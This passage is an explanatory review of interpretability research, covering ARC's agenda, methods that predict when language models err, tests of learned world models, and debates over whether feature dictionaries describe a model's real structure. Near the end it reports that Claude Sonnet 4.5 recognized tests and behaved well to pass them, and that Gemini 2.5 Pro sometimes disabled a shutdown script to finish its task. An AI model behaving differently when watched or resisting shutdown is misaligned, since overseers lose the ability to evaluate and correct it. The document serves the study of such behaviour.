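Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the method doesn't account for. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests describing that structure as a more specific random process that could have produced the weights. This amounts to compressing the weights, much as the patterns compressed the Boolean circuit from 45 bits to 22. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher says that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which continues the idea behind the glider detector, is mostly on hold.

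In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who left ARC in 2025, questioned whether there is a clear line between facts that need an explanation and facts that don't. The tendency of "Obama" to follow "Barack" is just a fact about the text people write. ARC had also considered treating some learned facts as unexplainable, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. But a method that allowed this might also accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation, and miss a model that is truthful only when it predicts it will be checked. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, replied that ARC now intends to explain everything inside a computation and accept unexplained facts only about the data, which makes the goal clearer and much more ambitious.

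In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search run alongside training could produce both. Christiano gives this second bet a less than 50% chance of being right. Christiano also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

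## Testing descriptions by what they predict

ARC's methods don't yet work on trained language models, but we can test a description more directly by using it to predict what a network will do on inputs that weren't used to find it, then running the network to check. The maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to an untrained model would have failed this test, since they stopped working when the names changed. If people want descriptions mainly for untested cases, as Geiger and colleagues argue, this test comes close to measuring what they want.

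### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, looked for variables inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used them to predict which of its answers would be wrong. They took a high-level description from earlier research for each of five tasks:

- picking the indirect object in a story about two people
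- judging whether a price lies between two others
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to hide all knowledge of Harry Potter

They located each description's variables with distributed alignment search, using only familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. Then they changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter to the task, such as adding typos or writing the names in Chinese. These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

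Their main method is called counterfactual simulation. In the story task, the key variable records whether the answer is the first name or the second. Suppose a new prompt has Li Bai and Du Fu working at a school, and Li Bai decides to give someone a book. The answer should be Du Fu, the second name. To score the model's answer, we do the following:

1. Take a familiar prompt that the model gets right, such as one where Juana and Kristi are at work and Kristi gives a book to Juana, the first name.
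2. Copy the variable from the new prompt's run into this one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Kristi", the second name.
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts and take the share of successes.

If the variable from the new prompt works normally in familiar prompts, the model is probably solving the new prompt in its usual way, so we predict it will answer correctly.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, the probability it gave its own answer. The other was a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers, which uses the model's state but not information about how the model does the task. Each score in the table is the chance that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four versions.

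| Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names in the story | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Worked examples that only use cities in Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| A misleading extra option in the exam | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| A reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

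Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average score was about 14% above the earlier baselines. It had no such lead on familiar prompts. For prices in dollars, it scored 0.907, while the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955. The probe had evidently learned signs of error that were reliable only for prompts like those it was trained on.

Part of the advantage comes from knowing the variable's location. In all six cases where that location differed from the end of the prompt, the same kind of probe scored 0.02 to 0.22 higher at the variable's location. But location alone isn't enough. Value probing, which scores an answer by how clearly a classifier can read the variable's value, reached only 0.611 with Chinese names.

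The method can also fail. For cities, it tests whether copying the variable makes the model repeat the country it named for the new city. If the variable holds the wrong country and the model reports it in the usual way, every swap succeeds and we wrongly predict that the model's answer is correct.

These predictions can help researchers choose between mappings. When Huang and colleagues compared mappings for the same variable, those with higher interchange-intervention accuracy usually predicted errors better, until the accuracy came close to 1. Swaps at some sites in early layers had strong effects, but those sites predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes the information there whether or not it answers correctly. If two sites have similar accuracy under swaps, the researchers suggest choosing the one that predicts errors better.

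That is a sensible tiebreaker, but they used it to choose between rival locations, not rival algorithms. Each task had only one description, and some descriptions contain very little. The one for cities has a single step between the question and the answer, where the model retrieves the country, and it doesn't explain how the model does this.

Good predictions don't require an explanation. On familiar stories, confidence alone scored 0.935, but it doesn't explain how the model finds the name. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to recognize balanced parentheses from data that fitted more than one rule. They could predict how the models would treat new kinds of input by observing attention patterns, without intervening. This was a toy task, but it shows that a non-causal description can predict behaviour on new inputs.

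### A model of orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained the model, which had 109 million parameters, on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions at regular intervals. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. An attractive explanation is that the model keeps track of masses, positions and velocities and uses Newton's laws to work out the next position from them.

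The researchers gave the network small amounts of data on new tasks and examined how it filled in the rest, rather than looking for these quantities inside it. A network that already tracks Newton's quantities should easily learn simple functions of them. They trained copies of the network on 100 such datasets. The copies often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in similar states.

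They also trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to the network's predictions. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. Predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time.

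The comparison is a little unfair because the transformer had to infer the masses. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit, so representing that mass would hardly help a network that only predicts orbits. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the true force at two moments in every test system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

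They conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one trained network's predictions, and a formula search can easily give unstable results when no simple formula fits. The experiment is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network uses several laws of its own.

A model can predict orbits well without including forces. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, decades before Newton explained why. Fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continuing the curve is enough to predict where the planet will go.

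Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, so the codes for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. After training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from these codes accounted for only 86% of its variation, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't apply an inverse-square law.

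Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions so that small errors would do less harm. These networks fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When the researchers also limited the network's input to the immediate past, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. Over a short enough interval, Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two, whereas fitting an ellipse requires more of the orbit. Whether Kepler's or Newton's description suits the network therefore depends on how much of the past it receives, and accurate predictions of orbits are compatible with both.

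### When part of the state is enough

A simpler example shows that a network can predict well without representing most of what we expect it to. A marker moves along a line of five positions. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, but it can't move past either end. Positions 2, 3 and 4 therefore allow the same moves. A network trained to predict legal moves has to detect when the marker is at an end, but its prediction at any given step doesn't depend on which middle position the marker is in.

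Vafa and colleagues found signs of the same thing in Othello, where different boards can allow the same moves. They took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real boards.

For a more systematic test, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 examples and measured how well its guesses for other games distinguished different boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. Legal moves therefore help predict which boards the network will confuse, while the description "it tracks the board" wrongly predicts that it will distinguish them all.

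A network may use information to choose moves without using it to generalize from a few new labels, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier evidence that an Othello network stores the board and uses it to choose moves. A network that represents every disc might still make similar predictions for two boards that differ by one disc. On a less arbitrary task, identifying which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. That would be hard to explain if the pretrained transformer represented only the legal moves.

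This kind of test has the advantage of needing no alignment map. The result depends only on which games lead to the same board, so it doesn't matter whether we describe discs by colour or by owner. For the same reason, the test can't distinguish two algorithms that use the same states. Someone also has to propose the states before the test, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning speed as a definition

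In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, the philosopher Morrison (2024) goes further and makes learning part of what implementation means. On this account, a network implements an algorithm because of how quickly it learns other mappings from inputs to outputs. Suppose a network turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and add two, or add one and double the result. Researchers usually decide by looking for a part of the network that holds 2x or x + 1. Morrison points out that they have found few such parts, perhaps because most networks don't have them, and proposes training the network on new mappings instead.

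| What the network does now | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | One, to the multiplier | Two |
| 2(x + 1) | Two, giving 4(x + ½) | One, to the multiplier |
| Recalls four memorized answers | Four | Four |

A network should learn a new mapping faster if it needs fewer changes to do so. Morrison trained two small networks, which differed only in their starting weights, on 2x + 2 and then trained each on six new mappings. One learned 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 faster, and the other learned 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2 faster. Morrison concludes that the first network might implement 2(x + 1) but doesn't implement 2x + 2, and that the second might implement 2x + 2 but doesn't implement 2(x + 1).

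This criterion involves no alignment map, so Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't undermine it. But the number of changes depends on how we write the algorithm. If we write 2(x + 1) as (x + 1) + (x + 1), getting to 4(x + 1) takes two more additions instead of one new multiplier. The starting weights may also speed up learning for reasons unrelated to any algorithm, and two networks are too few to rule this out.

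Morrison accepts that this definition makes the algorithm depend on the network's training data and on its learning rule, the procedure that adjusts its weights. Oddly, two networks with identical weights but different learning rules could then count as running different algorithms, even though they respond identically to every input and intervention. Learning speed seems useful for finding out how a network will respond to more training, but less convincing as a definition of what it computes now.

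### Planted errors in simulated systems

Nobody knows the correct high-level description of a real language model, so it is hard to know whether a test has identified the right one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* therefore starts from ten systems with agreed high-level descriptions, including a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, the MOS 6502 processor and a transformer compiled from a known program. The researchers corrupted these descriptions and tested which of more than thirty measures could distinguish the corrupted versions from the originals. Measures based on interventions did best. Checking whether a description matched the system's outputs, or whether the right variables could be read from the system's states, was not reliable enough.

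They also propose a new measure, the causal abstraction error, which averages the disagreement between a system and its description over many random interventions. Unlike interchange-intervention accuracy, it checks the intermediate variables as well as the output. It also adds noise to any part of the system that the description leaves out. The noise should make no difference if that part is irrelevant.

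The hardest tests were six small examples with errors that ordinary observation would miss.

| Error in the description | Interchange-intervention accuracy | New measure without added noise | Full new measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a hidden influence on the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It omits a backup path that is normally inactive | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It gives an intermediate variable the wrong values | Missed | Caught | Caught |
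| It includes an effect on the output that doesn't exist | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It is wrong about a value that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It leaves out a real effect of an intermediate variable | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Two of the results for interchange-intervention accuracy are puzzling. Swaps copy only values that some input produces, so they shouldn't catch the fifth error. They should catch the last one, where the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, but the description makes y depend on x alone. Copying m from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 changes y from 2 to 5, but the description predicts that y stays at 2. The benchmark probably computes the score differently from the usual definition.

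Whether the intermediate variable's values are wrong depends on the alignment map. The system doubles x to get m and then adds 3. The spoiled description triples x to get m, then multiplies by ⅔ and adds 3. If the alignment map multiplies the system's m by 1.5, this description is exactly right, including under interventions. It counts as an error only because the researchers fixed the map beforehand. They acknowledge that someone could still make a false description pass by choosing a complicated enough map.

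In the benchmark, about 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the spoiled descriptions. In the compiled transformer, which ranks the items in a list, the false description was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This happens less often in longer lists, and detecting the error 95% of the time took about 2.5 interventions per item. The number of interventions needed grows as the error becomes rarer and depends much less on the size of the network.

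Similarly, if a network for the pairs task misjudges one of the 100 ordered pairs of faces, the mistake affects about 2% of inputs. We would need about 150 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Which new inputs to try

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare this situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. They look and weigh the same, and we need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, a set of tests narrows the possible descriptions to a group that those tests can't distinguish, like the sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms before anyone tries the input (1, 2, 4).

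Joshi and colleagues also warn against claiming more than a test supports. If changing a model's internal state changes how often it refuses harmful requests, we know only that the state affects refusal on the prompts we tried. Other mechanisms may also contribute to refusal, and the effect may not hold for new ways of tricking the model.

We need some idea of the task before we can choose good test inputs. Huang and colleagues define a new kind of input as one that changes the prompt but not the method needed to solve it, partly because they can't see the model's training data. This definition is reasonable, but it assumes that we know which details are irrelevant. Changing every price from dollars to pounds leaves the comparison the same, but if we change only one price, the model needs an exchange rate, and its failure wouldn't count against the original description. The researchers also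 chose changes that clearly lowered the model's accuracy, so their ten cases are not a random sample of what the model might encounter.

The orbit experiment depends on a similar choice. Vafa and colleagues tested forces to find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. Someone who suspected that it was fitting ellipses would have trained it to predict the length and width of each orbit, and might have found that it learned these quickly. In the pairs task, a defender of the even-total description could dismiss the test that uses an object coded 2 by saying that the network was only meant to handle zeros and ones. The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides agreed on the new inputs and wrote down their predictions before anyone ran the network.

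## Whether the best explanation is true, useful or one of several

Suppose a description of a network has passed every test so far and is also the simplest and broadest candidate. People still disagree about what its success establishes, and the disagreement matters most when a rival description does just as well. Realists think the description has probably captured a structure the network really has. Instrumentalists accept it for prediction and control without calling it the network's real structure. Pluralists think several descriptions can be right about the same network, each for its own purpose.

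### Two dictionaries for one model

Such ties arise with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's states with a dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other dictionary pointed in roughly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30% of them. Two for a much smaller Pythia model shared 42%. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

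Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, so adding features doesn't seem to bring two runs closer to a common list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary should be treated as a useful way of dividing up a model's states, not as a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

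Two dictionaries can share no features and still do equally well. As a toy example, suppose a model's state consists of three numbers. Dictionary F has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Dictionary G has the directions (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3. No cosine between a feature in F and one in G is above 0.67, so they share no features by the 0.7 rule, but both can express the states in this table exactly.

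| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| State | (3, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Amounts of F1, F2 and F3 | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Amounts of G1, G2 and G3 | 1, 1, 4 | 3, 3, 0 |
| What the model does | Refuses | Complies |

Someone who uses F might propose that the model refuses when F1 is above 2, while someone who uses G might propose that it refuses when G3 is above 2. Both rules predict both answers. Steering, which means adding a feature to the state or subtracting it to change what the model does, also works with either feature, whichever rule the model follows. F1 and G3 point partly the same way, so adding 4 units of either to the harmless state raises both above 2, and subtracting 4 units of either from the harmful state brings both below 2.

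### The realist answer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend realism with Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument. Scientific theories accurately predict things that nobody had observed, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. So the theories are probably roughly true, and the things they mention, such as electrons, probably exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply the argument to the network, whose success on new data would be miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to the world. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation didn't roughly match the network's computation.

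In the toy example, the argument supports both rules equally, but they contradict each other. In the state (3, 0, 3), F1 is 3 and G3 is 1, so one rule predicts a refusal and the other predicts compliance. If the rule about F1 is true, the rule about G3 is false, but its success is no miracle, because G3 overlaps with F1 enough to rise and fall with it on the tested requests. The argument is stronger when the successes are more varied, because an overlap like this is less likely to hold across all of them.

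Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation, their name for the explanation implicit in the network's computations, is unique. Their argument for this is probably the one their missing cross-reference was meant to cite. But it supports only the claim that the network has some structure, and it doesn't follow that there is just one correct account of that structure.

A more modest realism is still possible when explanations tie. Joshi and colleagues describe a tradition, going back to Henri Poincaré, in which science gives us knowledge of relations rather than of the things related. On this view, the entities in our theories may change while the relations in the equations persist. Joshi and colleagues compare different sets of internal variables to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry.

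Suppose the toy model actually refuses when F1 + F2 is above 4. Someone who uses G can write this rule as "G1 + G2 + 4 × G3 is above 12". No experiment could favour one version, because they agree about every state. A realist of this kind would say both are true. But the rules about F1 and G3 disagree about (3, 0, 3), so they can't both be true.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found some support for this view in GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each and found that the features of one reappeared in the others about 75% of the time on average. Many features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group appeared in almost no others, and relatively few were in between. The features that rarely reappeared still lay in much the same lower-dimensional region of the state space in each dictionary. In a simulation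 where the researchers knew the true features, the dictionaries captured the right region but divided it up differently.

A realist can therefore claim more for a recurring feature, or for a region found in many runs, than for a feature found only once. But agreement between runs isn't independent confirmation. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are linear and rarely active. All 96 dictionaries could share an error from this assumption.

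### If the truth is too hard to understand

Even if a network has a single true structure, people may be unable to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the network relies on it and nobody could translate it into human terms. Their principle of explanatory optimism has two versions:

- Strong: people can understand everything important for the network's behaviour.
- Weak: people can understand most of the important behaviour.

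People may need a lot of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Both versions cover only intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They have in mind something like the class of universal computers. Just as each of those computers can simulate any other, each mind in the class might be able to understand any other.

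Joshi and colleagues cite work that gives a little evidence for the principle. In that work, chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts taken from the program AlphaZero. This shows that people can learn some of a machine's concepts, but it doesn't show how many they can't learn.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that if the weak version is false, mechanistic interpretability will fail to explain networks to people, and researchers who took it up for safety reasons should consider other work. People might then live in a world that depends on knowledge no human has. The problem of the bad lot would also get worse, since every candidate explanation that people could understand might leave out most of what matters.

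If only the strong version is false, the danger is harder to notice, because researchers could explain most behaviour well and still have no explanation of some important part, perhaps without knowing which part. They might still be able to predict that part, since ARC's estimates, for example, don't require anyone to understand them.

### Accepting a dictionary without believing in it

Instrumentalists can base their position on Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism (1980), which holds that a good theory must be empirically adequate, meaning right about what we can observe. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) adapts this view to explanations of AI systems and adds that a theory should be useful in practice but needn't be literally true about what we can't observe. Joshi and colleagues apply this to sparse autoencoders, whose features we can use to predict and steer a model without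 claiming that they are its real concepts.

In the toy example, an instrumentalist can use F or G, whichever is more convenient, but treating both rules as tools doesn't settle whether either is empirically adequate. We can put a network into any state and observe its output, so an empirically adequate rule also has to be right about (3, 0, 3), and at most one of the two is. Anyone who accepts a rule as empirically adequate is therefore making a prediction about states that nobody has tried.

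A tool that suits one job can also be wrong for another. Joshi and colleagues describe a probe that could read parts of speech from the language model BERT with more than 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so the probe was a poor guide to what BERT needs. Researchers often blur the distinction between what a probe can read from a model and what the model needs. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to assert more than the evidence supported.

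Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now measures progress by proxy tasks, objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal with future ones. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of misbehaviour in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing just two prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

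The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Measuring how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the model's states had not revealed the problem. The team still finds the autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal structures that would pass the proxy but fail the real goal. The two tested requests in the toy example are a proxy that both rules pass. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team recommends constantly asking how a proxy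 could diverge from the goal, and testing on different data. This is good advice, but following it means looking for rival descriptions and trying to eliminate them, which an instrumentalist might have hoped to avoid.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes the team's attempt to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. The team predicted that it would comply if the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, and it always did. This result is useful for stopping the behaviour in that setting. It is weaker evidence that the model was confused, because a model that preferred to keep running but obeyed clear orders would also have complied.

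### Two people betting on one pattern

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives the best-known argument for pluralism about patterns. Dennett printed black bars on a white background, using ten rows of 90 dots, and added random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the noise is light, saying "bars, with these exceptions" takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

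Jones sees the bars and treats everything else as noise. Brown has found a more complicated pattern that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Each bets on the next dot and allows for errors when choosing odds. If both patterns are real, both bettors get rich. Brown makes fewer errors, but Jones works out predictions faster and can place more bets. We may have no reason to call one of them right and the other wrong.

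Suppose Jones's pattern is wrong about 25% of the dots and Brown's about 5%. With an efficient code, listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits for Jones and 260 for Brown. Brown's description must also include his extra rule. If that rule takes less than about 470 bits, Brown's description is shorter, and surprise accounting would favour it. If the rule takes 600 bits, Jones's description is shorter, but both are still below 900 bits, so both patterns count as real.

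Dennett adds that the choice depends on how quickly we can spot the pattern, how much effort we can spend and "how dangerous errors are". Engineers mostly use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate.

Something similar holds for feature dictionaries. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right region of a model's state space, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the right individual features. Two dictionaries that divide the same region differently could then be equally good for steering but not for editing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists but accept some of this. They endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that we also have to choose what precision means.

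Dennett contrasts this view with that of Jerry Fodor, who would accept a pattern in people's beliefs as real only if it appeared in the structures of their brains. Dennett replies that many small causes can together produce an orderly pattern that no single process follows. A network might likewise behave almost exactly as an algorithm predicts without storing the algorithm's variables anywhere. A pluralist could use the algorithm to predict the network's behaviour, but shouldn't expect an intervention on one of those variables to have the predicted effect.

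Dennett's test counts a pattern as real if using it to describe the data saves even a single bit, so a huge number of patterns are real, and calling a description real does little to recommend it. Pluralism also does not allow contradictory predictions about the same case to both be true. If Jones bets that the next dot is black and Brown bets that it is white, one of them loses. Both can still be right to keep using their patterns, because they get rich by knowing how often each pattern fails.

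### The cases a simple account leaves out

Jones can afford to lose many small bets, but Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that AI safety is different. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people can keep in mind an explanation of about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, we would probably not have needed such a large model. Much of the model's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in these cases. They quote Bob Rehder of New York University as writing that explaining leads people to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions.

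The results for GPT-2 show how easily this can happen. The features that hardly ever reappeared were active on 0.18% of words and word pieces, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. It would be natural to leave them out of an explanation, and many do seem harmless, since they respond to punctuation or fragments of words. But an average over ordinary text is a poor test of whether a feature matters in rare cases. Something that happens on one prompt in 10,000 barely changes the average, however much damage it does, and we would need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

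One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to fit in a paragraph, since people can use a long manual without memorizing it. Brown's pattern also shows that we can add detail where errors would be serious, if we know where that is. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. But their objection applies to that approach too, because it also simplifies the network, and a direction that works on common prompts may fail on rare ones.

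Another reply is that partial coverage is still worth having. Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques cover the rest. Taken literally, those figures leave about 19% uncovered. Adding other techniques helps little if they also miss the thoughts that are hardest to read.

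The most promising reply, in principle, is to use the simple account to find its own exceptions. We can use it to predict what the network will do and examine every case where the prediction is wrong. With a dictionary, we could also watch for unusual activity in the region where the unstable features lie. That region is similar from run to run, so we wouldn't need to decide which set of features is right. These methods would detect only exceptions that show up as prediction errors or unusual activity, and we might discover a prediction error only after the harm was done.

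### What one may say about an untested request

Suppose a request that nobody has run yet would put the toy model in the state (3, 0, 3), where the rules about F1 and G3 disagree.

| | What someone may say beforehand |
|---|---|
| Realist about F1 | The model will refuse, because it uses F1 to decide |
| Instrumentalist | Both rules worked on earlier requests, but this one is different, so there is no basis for a forecast yet |
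| Pluralist | One rule predicts a refusal and the other doesn't, so how to treat the request depends on which mistake would cost more |

The realist's claim is the most useful but the least justified, because the earlier tests supported G3 just as well. Evidence from inside the model could give it more support. If the next layer's weights read the state along F1, the realist has a good reason to predict a refusal, and the instrumentalist has the same reason to rely on the rule about F1.

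For a real model, the claim might be that a steering direction that produces refusals in English will also work on requests in code or in another language. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of prompts, affects refusal without changing much else, and combines with the model's other computations as expected. Without such evidence, the practical question is the pluralist's question of how bad each kind of mistake would be. If answering a harmful request is much worse than refusing a harmless one, the operator should block the new kind of request until someone has tested the direction on it.
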